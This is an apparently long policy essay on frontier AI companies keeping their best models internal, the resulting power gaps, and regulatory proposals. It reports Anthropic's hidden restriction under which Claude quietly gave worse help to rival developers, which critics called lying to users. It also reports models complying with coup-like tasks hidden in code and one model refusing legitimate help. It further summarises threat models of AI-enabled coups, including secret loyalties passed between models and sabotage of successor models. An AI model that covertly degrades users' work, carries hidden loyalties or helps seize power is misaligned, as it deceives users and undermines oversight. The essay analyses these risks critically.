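Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban technically would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it. This argument has some merit if one thinks that a faster race is dangerous and that less careful companies would benefit most from Claude's help. But the restriction also protected Anthropic's lead. Its own researchers presumably kept the full model, so they alone could have used it for Engelbart's bootstrapping.

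Researchers objected strongly to Anthropic's restrictions on Claude. Elie Bakouch of the start-up Prime Intellect said they amounted to lying to the user and set a very bad precedent, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

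A hidden restriction can do more harm than a refusal. If Claude refuses to help, a researcher can use another company's model and lose an hour, but if it quietly writes a poor version of a training program, the researcher may conclude that a good idea doesn't work and drop it. The small share of traffic is not very reassuring, because a few developers working on the most advanced models would make up only a tiny part of Claude's use.

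Anthropic soon told Wired that it would make the safeguards visible, and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right", according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Anthropic did not promise to remove the safeguards. The change helps honest researchers, who can now see when to switch to something else. As long as other companies sell models that are nearly as good, a visible restriction probably does little to slow a rival down. It would matter much more if Anthropic were far ahead, or if the other leading companies adopted similar restrictions.

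### Profits, data, talent and favoured start-ups

A lead can also grow without any AI research if it brings in things that help the leader stay ahead, most obviously money. A company with a better model earns more, buys more chips and trains a better model again. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. He estimates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026.

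The flywheel has clearly helped the leading companies as a group get ahead of everyone else, since very few others can afford their data centres. But it has not protected OpenAI, which had a huge lead in customers after it launched ChatGPT. Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. At those rates, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's would grow at least sixfold in two years. Competition also limits how much a leader can earn from a better model. Todd expects prices to be lower than the value customers get, because open-weight models are so cheap.

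Profits probably compound less for customers with early access. A trading firm that makes more money with a better model can spend it on more computing power and data. But it will find fewer good trades as it invests more, and its rivals will get a similar model within months. Hibbard worried that wealth and machine intelligence would reinforce each other. For that to happen, money would have to keep buying a better model than other people have, but at the moment it mostly buys more use of the same model.

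Data may give AI companies a more durable advantage. Anthropic's study of wrong turns used records of its own researchers working with Claude. Such records show where an expert went wrong, what the expert did next and how it turned out, and a university can't download them. They would help teach a model the research judgement it still lacks, although Anthropic has not said it uses them this way. But a model learns much less from the thousandth example of a common mistake than from the first, and competitors can train on a public model's answers to recover some of what it has learned.

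Talented people like to work with the best tools, which are currently inside a few companies. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, recently joined Anthropic. Anthropic also offered a job to a member of METR's assessment team, who declined. A colleague without that conflict of interest then checked the team member's work. If hiring was the biggest cause of Anthropic's acceleration, as one of its researchers thought, attracting talent could be an important way for a lead to grow.

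But people also leave leading companies, and they take with them knowledge of which ideas worked and which wasted months, even if they take no documents. That is how Xerox got much of what Engelbart's lab had learned. Such departures might narrow the gap less if AI does most of the research, because a company's advantage would then depend more on its models and chips, which stay when employees leave.

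Favoured start-ups are the simplest test of whether a head start grows. Suppose a start-up gets a model three months before its competitor and can write software twice as fast with it. When the model becomes public, the start-up has done work that would have taken six months at the old speed, and the competitor has done three months' worth. Both then work at the faster speed. Two years later the start-up has done 54 months' worth and the competitor 51, so the start-up's lead has shrunk from 100 per cent to 6 per cent.

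The start-up does better if it used those three months to get something its competitor can't get later, such as a patent or a five-year contract with a chain of hospitals. It also does better if it receives every new model early, though it would then depend on an AI company that could end the arrangement or launch a competing product.

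## Could exclusive access let a few people dominate everyone else?

A few people with exclusive access to a very advanced model might be able to take over a country, but only if AI could replace most of the soldiers, officials and engineers who would otherwise have to cooperate. Nobody has AI like that yet. People who control access to a model can also dominate a company or country that can't work without it, by threatening to withdraw it. This is already possible with today's AI.

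### How a small group might seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the fullest argument for the stronger claim. It concerns AI that surpasses the top human experts at designing weapons, controlling military systems, planning strategy, running a government, persuading people and breaking into computers. Each of these abilities directly helps someone take or keep control. If AI could do a person's work with no more computation than a human brain uses, Forethought estimates that by 2030 one company could run millions or even billions of copies, day and night.

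If everyone had such AI, people could keep each other in check, so Forethought's argument depends on a few people getting it to themselves. Forethought expects fewer companies to compete at the frontier, because training costs keep rising and the first company to automate AI research might pull away from the others. A government might also merge the leading projects to keep out spies.

Access could narrow within a company too. Today many employees can use the strongest models because the company relies on those employees for research. Once AI does the research, the company will no longer have to share its best model with hundreds of researchers. It will also have good reasons to restrict access as models become more dangerous, but a chief executive could demand unmonitored access on grounds of productivity or legal liability, and a head of state could do the same by citing national security.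 A few people at the top could then have much stronger AI than anyone else realises.

A few people with exclusive access would still need others to obey them. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse. Forethought argues that AI could remove this check in two ways. An institution might openly replace its staff with AI that obeys its leader, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. Or someone might give AI a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. A chief executive could tell the company's AI researchers to build a secret loyalty into the next model, and that model would build it into its successor. Eventually an army might buy a descendant of these models to control its robots.

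Forethought describes four ways to turn exclusive access to AI into military force. A leader could command autonomous weapons that obey one person, trigger secret loyalties in other weapons, hack into weapons, or secretly build new ones. The leader would not need to control the whole army. Some of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

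A leader could also use AI to take power by more traditional means. AI could help a president win elections, find loopholes in the constitution and prosecute opponents selectively. Governments often have legal powers that they can't fully use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit.

Stix and colleagues describe how such a concentration of power could begin inside an AI company without anyone planning a coup. In their scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model and use it first for the company's business, then gradually for their own ends. Corporate wrongdoing normally involves intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, but an AI system could do the work without either. Outsiders might also miss the usual warning signs, because a company whose AI quickly improves its own software can become far more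 capable without building a new data centre.

Stix and colleagues also consider a government that comes to depend on a company's private model for its most important decisions. The company might end up with much of the government's power without trying to take it.

### Which steps need autonomous AI

Forethought said in 2025 that all of this would require AI far more capable than what existed then. But some steps need much less capable AI than others. The table separates steps people could take with AI that assists them from steps that would need AI working with little human involvement.

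| Step | Possible with augmented people | Needs highly autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting exclusive use | Restricting a model to a few executives or officials | Continuing the research without the researchers |
| Political strategy | Planning campaigns, finding legal loopholes | Replacing thousands of campaign staff or officials |
| Secret loyalties | Training crude ones, with a lot of technical work | Hiding them well and passing them on to new models |
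| Hacking the military | Finding and exploiting flaws | Using the hacked weapons without soldiers |
| Secret arms production | Designing some of the weapons | Building them without human workers |

The person who leads the coup still sets the aims, so in one sense this is an extreme case of augmentation. But it is very different from giving a lawyer a better research assistant, because the dangerous steps all depend on AI that can do the work of people who might have refused.

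Progress since 2025 has been uneven across these steps. Companies already restrict some models, and AI has become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. But even the best public models could not meet Epoch AI's standard for ordinary office tasks, and no army has replaced its soldiers with robots.

Political strategy is the easiest step to take with existing AI, but it is unclear how much exclusive access would help. Forethought is unsure how large an advantage AI will have over people in strategy and persuasion. A sitting president with a loyal party and a mediocre model is probably more dangerous than an unpopular executive with an excellent model.

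### Rivals, staff and physical obstacles

Rival companies are the most obvious obstacle now, because the leading companies' models are close in capability and open-weight models are not far behind. Forethought argues that this could change quickly once AI speeds up its own development. The top company could extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

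Forethought also thinks a serious risk would remain even if several companies were equally capable. A chief executive who wanted to overthrow a government would have to defeat the army, not the company's competitors. Competitors reduce this risk only if someone uses their models to inspect that company's models, or if the army buys from several companies. Competition also does little to stop a president who already commands the army and can buy from all of them.

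Staff could refuse to take part in a plot, or report it. The plotters need their researchers until AI can replace them, and AI is still weak at choosing research directions. Staff also talk, as the leaks to Axios about unreleased models showed, but many employees knew about those models. If only five people knew about a plot and AI did the rest of the work, far fewer people could report it.

If Lifland and his co-authors are right about how soon AI could replace a company's researchers, this obstacle could disappear in 2027. Staff could then still prevent a coup only if companies kept people involved in work that no longer required them.

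The physical world is slower to change. Weapons need factories, parts and electricity, and a private army would normally attract attention long before it could fight a national one. Forethought responds that AI could eventually run the factories too. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could reduce to less than $1. A company with a huge robot industry could then switch from making ordinary drones to making armed ones before anyone noticed.

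In Forethought's illustration, the company earns trillions of dollars and openly builds this industry. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive responds with an army of tiny drones. This is possible, but several government agencies would have to let one company acquire enormous industrial power and fail to act until it was too late. The robots would also have to become much better.

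Hacking could be a shorter route to dominance, but only if autonomous weapons are already in wide use. Armies use many different systems, so it is hard to break into enough of them at once. Forethought thinks this variety could offer less protection if AI from a single company designed most of the new systems, because those systems might share the same flaws.

Courts and legislatures can stop a leader who openly breaks the law, but they are less effective against one who removes checks on power gradually and mostly by legal means. Forethought worries that a government which taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Strikes would also lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

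There are several routes to a coup, but each has many steps, any of which could fail. If a route has five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, the whole route has about a 3 per cent chance. With four such routes, all independent, the chance that at least one works is about 12 per cent. The real routes are not independent, because they all need very advanced AI, but someone can still doubt every step and reasonably take the risk seriously.

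Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Forethought's Tom Davidson, estimates a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. This is a judgement about technology that does not exist, and there are no past AI-enabled coups to check it against. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), also an interview, Davidson treats coups by heads of state and coups by companies as separate risks. According to *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, some people fear the head of an AI company most, some fear a head of state most, and others think power could become concentrated without anyone deliberately seeking it.

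### Models that refuse to help

If AI replaces the people who might refuse an illegal order, developers could train the AI to refuse instead. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay published by the California Law Review, quotes Anthropic's instruction that its model Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

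Current models follow such rules only some of the time. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios, such as tracking down protest organisers or rigging an AI system to hide safety problems from inspectors. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 went along with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent.

Hall then hid the purpose in computer code. The models were asked for harmless-looking changes, such as a bug fix, to a program clearly meant for something like a social credit system. All five complied almost every time. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, added a logging feature to software that gave worse answers to a company's critics. Other AI models graded the responses, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human ratings, but the difference between direct requests and code was very large.

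Hidden purposes are a serious problem because a competent plotter would divide the work of a coup into thousands of small tasks, most of which would look like ordinary engineering. A human programmer might ask a colleague what the program was for. Models can get better at spotting hidden purposes, and according to Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, Anthropic now uses the test in developing its models. Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it than its predecessors, and Mythos seemed to do better still.

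In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on a much wider range of requests, from office politics to government. They distinguished between gaining power without taking it from anyone, reducing someone else's power, and gaining power at someone else's expense, which they call power grabbing. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests of the first kind, 14.5 per cent of the second and 23.6 per cent of the third. Refusal rates rose in the same order for every model.

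The models refused 13.8 per cent of requests to help take power from an individual and 41.3 per cent of requests to help take it from a whole society. They were right to refuse more often when a whole society was the target, but they still helped with more than half of those requests. Some of the help they gave was acceptable, because the requests never specified illegal means and people can legitimately take power from others by winning an election or a promotion. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, so the models might behave differently in normal use.

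Across all the requests that involved power, models were somewhat less likely to help people who were already dominant. They were also less likely to help users who claimed to be AI agents, and for power grabs, the odds of a refusal were about twice as high for these users. This might slow a coup in which AI systems pass orders to one another, though not if the plotter had trained those systems to be loyal.

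Refusal can also protect people who already have power. *Blind Refusal* (2026) gives examples of models refusing to help people get around rules that have lost their moral authority. In one, a user's group left water in the desert for refugees, which a new law had made a crime. GPT-5.4 Mini Thinking refused to help the user disable a truck's GPS tracker. There are good reasons for a model not to help people evade the law. But if a group seized power and rewrote the law, a model that always obeyed the law would help the new rulers and refuse to help the resistance.

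None of these tests covers the people with the most privileged access. Hall points out that the head of an AI company who could change the model at will would have tremendous power that no test of the public version could detect. A company can train a model not to refuse requests, and developers already do this when they make helpful-only models for testing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which contains the rule about concentrating power, covers its general-access models but not all of its specialised ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, adds that Anthropic has not stated who can change the document or who must approve changes.

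Refusals therefore protect well against an ordinary customer but only weakly against a chief executive. To strengthen them, a company would have to ensure that no single person could retrain the model or get an unrestricted copy.

Letting models decide which orders are legitimate also raises a political objection. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Pete Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. He had a point, even if the limits were sensible. A model that refuses an unlawful order protects democracy, but a private company that decides what counts as unlawful gains some power over an elected government.

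### Power that nobody uses

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours how a small group could rule without a coup. In this scenario, AI makes people richer and they vote for whoever offers them the most. Elections continue, but behind the scenes a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and influence what people believe. Most people don't object, because their lives are getting better.

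In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a comfortable life is not enough to make people free. He asks the reader to imagine a slave whose kind master never interferes, so the slave can do as he likes. But the master could interfere at any time, and the slave has to stay on good terms with him. For Pettit, one person dominates another if they have the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not they ever use it.

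For Pettit, a power to interfere is domination when the people subject to it don't have enough control over it. A tax office can take people's money without dominating them, because it can do so only under laws that citizens can challenge in court and change at elections.

An AI company's power over a customer can grow every year without the company doing anything, because the customer becomes less able to manage without its model. Suppose a translation agency lets most of its translators go and uses a single company's model instead. The AI company could then raise the price, remove a feature or close the account. In the first month, the agency could ask its former translators to come back. Five years later, they would have other jobs, and the agency would have promised its clients a speed that no human team could match.

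Such a customer may hold back criticism or a competing product before anyone threatens it. Some of Pettit's critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that a power reduces people's freedom only to the extent that its owner is likely to use it or that others have to adapt to it. On their view, an AI company that would never cut off a paying customer is much less of a threat. A foreign customer of an American company might still worry about what the US government would do.

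Governments have already shown that they can withdraw a model. A US export-control order in June 2026 kept Fable 5 offline until 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The AI educator Andrew Ng wrote in *open platforms beat power plays* in June that many countries, including American allies, had seen how suddenly the United States could cut off their access. In Pettit's terms, the order revealed a power that Washington already had and kept after lifting the order. It held that power over foreign customers, who had no vote in the United States.

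But a withdrawal of less than three weeks is far from lasting domination. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, reserve the term "extreme" for cases where a small group gains power through AI, severely disempowers a majority of people, and becomes so entrenched that nobody can reverse it. In one route they describe, the owner of AI infrastructure that governments and industries can't do without could use it to dictate terms and resist regulation. The events of 2026 show that some people can cut off others' access, but not that a majority has lost its power or that anyone has become impossible to remove.

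### Can customers just switch?

One objection is that customers can switch to another provider. Pettit accepts the principle in *Freedom in the Market* (2006), where he argues that workers who can easily find another job are not at the mercy of any one employer. Similarly, a company that can replace Claude with GPT or Gemini in an afternoon is not at Anthropic's mercy.

Every supplier also has some power to interfere. A bakery can refuse to sell someone bread, but few people worry about this because they can go to another bakery. They worry more about a power company cutting off their electricity, and most countries restrict when it can disconnect a home. AI models are currently somewhere between the two, because customers can choose from several suppliers but have few of the legal protections that electricity customers have.

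How easily a customer can switch depends on what it uses the model for. An office that uses a chatbot to draft emails could switch in a day. The US government gave itself six months to stop using Anthropic's tools after the two fell out, which suggests that a large organisation needs much longer. The dispute also shows that a supplier can depend on its customer, since the Pentagon was important enough to Anthropic to put pressure on it by threatening to leave.

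Being able to switch providers protects customers less if the alternatives become unavailable at the same time. In late June 2026, a company that had lost Fable could not have moved to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was open only to about 20 approved customers. The company could still use older models from OpenAI or Fable's developer, so for most purposes this was an inconvenience. It would have been a more serious problem for a security firm whose competitor was one of the 20.

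Different models can also depend on the same suppliers. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A customer that switches models may therefore still use the same chips and even the same data centre.

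An AI company's power over its customers is also harder to see than an electric utility's. Customers notice a blackout, but if a model starts giving worse answers without notice, as Anthropic once planned for people building competing models, they may not know they have a reason to switch.

There is little evidence so far of AI companies using their power over customers to get something unrelated, such as political support. Competition is one likely reason, but it would protect customers less if one company pulled far ahead. Another is an honest chief executive, but customers would still be subject to that executive's power, just as the slave in Pettit's example is still dominated by a kind master.

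Changing companies may not solve the problem for a foreign country. If a German bank moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, the US government could still cut it off. The bank could avoid that risk by using an open-weight model, but it would then be a few months behind. Most offices could accept that delay, but it would be harder for a national cyber defence agency, because open models are further behind in security work.

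## What do the rules require, and what would narrow the gap?

California and the European Union require AI companies to assess the dangers of models they use internally, and New York will from January 2027. None of these laws limits how long a company can keep a model to itself or gives anyone else a right to use it. Several proposals would go further, but a model that helps outsiders catch up may also help attackers.

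### California, New York and the European Union

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main laws as they stood in January 2026. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, dates from September 2025. It requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review those assessments when it decides to release a model or to use one "extensively" inside the company. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

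Every three months, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its internal risk assessments. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Lawmakers also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to have these duties.

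Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also let employees who work on such risks report concerns anonymously. These reports matter for secret models because employees may be the only people who know what a model has done.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical rules on internal use. It allows only 72 hours for most incident reports but does not protect whistleblowers. It also requires large developers to register, and they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Registration is already open, and the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI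 Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The law would not cover a model that a company built and used only in California, but it would probably apply if an employee used the model from a New York office.

The New York law places duties on AI developers, but not on companies that only use other developers' models or build products on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It therefore doesn't require a bank that gets a model months early to tell the state anything.

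The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for violations since August 2026. Kwon and Casper think the Act probably covers companies' internal use of their own models. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use, and a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. A model that edits the company's code with in-house tools would qualify. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but they argue that using a model to build commercial models is product development.

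Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code covers risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but it requires a detailed report on the model's abilities and test results only when the model goes on the market. For a model that stays in-house, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to get mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures. That expectation is hard to reconcile with their argument that internal use can put a model on the market. If the Commission accepted that argument, it could presumably ask for detailed reports for in-house models too.

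### What regulators still can't see

Neither American law defines "extensive" internal use. The threshold could depend on how many employees use a model, how long they use it or how much they rely on it. A company that is still training a model its engineers use every day could call that use development rather than deployment.

The laws also work badly for models that keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it a little more or connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough for the company to report. Public models change less often because customers want a stable product.

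The biggest problem is that regulators depend on what companies tell them. Customers and journalists soon discover what a public model can do, but they can't test a secret one. The American laws require summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither state had a way to check them. New York's register will show which companies have frontier models, but not what those models are. A federal bill from September 2025 would have let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have had to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper point out that nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site.

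Both states may soon go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November, recommends independent testing during training, development and deployment, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom has already signed one law on independent organisations that verify AI safety and another that creates a register of AI auditors. But the recommendations are not law, and his term ends in January. In New York, a proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require independent audits and might limit the computing power companies can use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

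Starting with weak disclosure rules is reasonable if they lead to better ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence while AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to know which detailed rules would work. The paper still calls on California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also come to support stricter rules on internal use. In June, he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block a model's deployment after independent testing. In November, he extended the proposal to training and internal use, and said every frontier company should have to admit outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. METR's visit to Anthropic suggests that such evaluators can learn a lot, but that the public may not hear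 most of it.

### Safety rules and fair access

Even perfect enforcement of these laws would not make access fair, because they address catastrophic risk. An AI company could give one trading firm its best model six months before everyone else, and the firm could make a fortune at the expense of slower traders. The company would not have broken these laws if the early access created no risk of an accident or attack causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

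Safety rules can widen the gap slightly. Under SB 53, a developer has to publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model to others, but not before it uses the model internally. The report is a small burden for a company that expects billions in sales. Requiring government approval before release would give developers a much stronger reason to keep a model in-house, unless internal use required approval too.

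Competition law is better suited to unfair access, but it would be hard to use here because American companies are generally free to choose their customers. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust claim that a telephone company had failed to share its network properly with rivals. The Court treated *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a ski company had ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller competitor, as close to the limit of what antitrust law covers. If an AI company launched a competing product and then cut off a security firm's access, that firm would therefore have a better case than one that never had access.

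European law is stricter with dominant companies. The traditional test, from the 1998 *Bronner* case, is whether access is indispensable to a competitor and whether the dominant company has a good reason to refuse it. In 2025 the EU's highest court relaxed this test for platforms built for others to use, in a case about Google's refusal to let a charging app work with Android Auto, its system for cars. A model that a company sells through an API might count as such a platform, but one it has never let outsiders use probably would not.

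Anyone bringing a case would also have to show that the AI company was dominant, or in the United States that it had monopoly power or was close to getting it. That is difficult while Anthropic and OpenAI have roughly equal public models and an open-weight model is about three months behind. The company could also defend a refusal on safety grounds. Even a successful case could come too late, since the Android Auto judgment came more than six years after the app's developer had asked Google for access, and exclusive access to a given level of AI has recently lasted months.

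Competition law could also discourage the leading companies from agreeing to hold back their strongest models for safety, because it would be an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell. A law requiring them all to wait would avoid this problem.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposes banning companies from using a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and letting a qualified agency extend the ban (quoted in full in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The ban is meant to stop AI from building its own successors without human understanding, while still allowing the routine ways AI companies use models now.

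At the recent pace of progress, models' time horizons grow by about 46 per cent in 60 days and 76 per cent in 90, so researchers who had to wait that long would go without roughly that much improvement in their tools. Under Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, its researchers go without only about 9 per cent.

Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, modelled a rule that would impose a wait on every small improvement from January 2027. In his model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. Anthropic's other recent step, starting its next pretraining run at least six weeks late, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the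 model, because research continues in the meantime.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström supposes that dangerous AI is six generations of Claude away, in which case six 14-day waits would delay it by at most 12 weeks.

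The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) cites pressure from investors and competitors as the reason for the difference between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. This is a good argument for a law, since a company that waits falls behind unless its rivals must wait too. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers, and the wait would delay useful models along with dangerous ones.

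The rule would also be hard to enforce. If an engineer uses the new model to fix a program that filters training data, that could count as either research on future models or ordinary maintenance. A company could also split one large improvement into several small ones, so that no model is "significantly" better than the last.

Amodei's rule does not require anyone to release a model, which is the more serious problem for the public. While the public waited, Anthropic's staff could still use the model for mathematics, security work or business strategy. The rule would make it harder for a company's lead to grow by itself, but people outside the company would not get the model any sooner.

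### Patel's amendment

Dwarkesh Patel would keep the wait but start it at public release. A company could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 12 February. Under Amodei's longest initial wait, it could use the model for AI research from 1 April. Under Patel's rule, it would have to wait until 13 May, and if it never released the model, it could never use it for that research.

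This would reverse the incentive to keep the best model secret. A company that wanted its next model quickly would have to release the current one quickly, so it would have a reason to hire more people to build safeguards and arrange hosting, work that now only slows it down. Patel also hopes that public use would reveal faults the company had missed and show governments and voters how capable AI had become.

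The amendment wouldn't require a company to release every model it trained, and it would let the company take time to build safeguards and keep a less restricted version for itself. In Patel's example from 2026, Anthropic could have used Mythos for AI research as long as Fable was on public sale. Insiders would therefore still have fewer restrictions than the public, even when both used the same underlying model.

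The rule might also lead companies to release a public version that barely complies. They could charge a very high price, allow each customer only a few questions a day, or block so many subjects that the model was useless for most work. A law would need minimum standards for price, capacity and refusals, and regulators would have to update them for every new kind of model.

### Too dangerous to release but safe to use?

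Releasing a model more widely narrows the gap but can give attackers a dangerous tool. Restricting it protects people from those attackers, but then fewer people get its benefits and the power that comes with them. In cybersecurity, giving defenders access first is a sensible compromise, though someone still has to choose which defenders get it.

Patel replies that a model too risky for the public is also too risky to build its successor. He compares a company that keeps such a model for internal use to someone who thinks their pit bull is too dangerous for the park and so leaves it at home with the baby. If the company's monitoring can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, he argues, it can't be trusted to catch a group of agents secretly corrupting the training of the next model.

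This works well when the company can't control the model. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that some unreleased models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. If they are right, giving those models access to a company's training systems would be reckless, however much the company trusted its staff.

But a model can also be dangerous because it obeys people. One that always does what its user wants, including designing a virus, could be quite safe with a careful researcher and disastrous on public sale. To use invented numbers, suppose one person in a million wants to make such a virus, and one in a hundred of those people gets past the safeguards. Among 100 million public users, there would be about 100 would-be attackers, and one would be expected to succeed. Among the company's 3,000 employees, the chance of even one would-be attacker is about 0.3 per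 cent.

A company must solve some problems before releasing a model publicly that it need not solve before letting the model build its successor, so Patel is not quite right that the first set of problems is a subset of the second. A public model has to withstand millions of strangers trying to trick it, while a company can choose who uses an internal one and ban biology questions altogether. It can also cut the internal model off from the internet and record everything it does, which would be harder to justify with customers' private work.

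Ninety days without trouble may also prove little. In a LessWrong post, AdamYedidia is largely persuaded by Patel but less convinced that a trouble-free public release is strong evidence that a model can safely build its successor. Customers mostly ask for help with emails, code and homework. A model disposed to sabotage its successor would have little opportunity to do so in that work, and might behave perfectly until it had the chance.

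Patel's argument therefore applies only to some reasons for holding a model back. A company that fears losing control of a model should not use it for AI research, but a company that fears public misuse may have a good reason to keep the model in-house. The company will prefer to give whichever reason lets it continue its research, so someone else should check that reason. Evaluators with employee-like access could do this if they were free to publish their conclusions.

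Developers also have options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. Anthropic's filters and its code-scanning product already give customers many of the benefits of a restricted model without its most dangerous uses. These methods should work as long as the dangerous abilities are confined to particular subjects, such as virology. They would work less well if the danger came from a model's general skill at planning or persuasion, because a filter that blocked those skills would make the model useless.

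### Howard's rule for the leader

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2026) suggested a more radical rule in June, after Anthropic announced hidden limits on how much Fable 5 would help other developers. Under this rule, the lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could. Howard does not want to slow AI down and would rather make it as widely available as possible. He argued that a leading company that says it wants a slowdown should start by restricting itself.

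The frontier could still advance under this rule, although Howard says it would stop by definition. The leader could improve its model with older tools, and a rival using the best model could overtake the leader. The rule would then apply to the rival, and the old leader could use the rival's model to regain the lead. The frontier would keep moving, perhaps quickly, but no company could easily stay far ahead.

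The rule would do more than Amodei's to stop a lead from growing, because it would turn having the best model into a handicap. But companies would lose one of their main rewards for building the best model, so they might avoid first place. A company could release a model slightly worse than its rival's and keep a better one secret, so the ranking would have to include unreleased models. Even public models are hard to rank, since the best one in mathematics may not be the best in software engineering.

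Howard's rule also conflicts with Patel's suggestion that public models might refuse to help with frontier AI research. Patel worries about foreign rivals, and they are among the "everyone else" who would benefit from the rule. Limiting the rule to companies that met certain safety standards would reduce this danger, but someone would have to decide which companies met them.

### A public research commons

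Another approach is to give outsiders more resources instead of restraining insiders. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski calls for a large research commons between universities, industry and government. It would need frontier-scale computing power, access to the strongest models, excellent researchers and technical staff, and money from governments and philanthropists. Scientists could then work near the frontier and publish their findings without joining a private lab.

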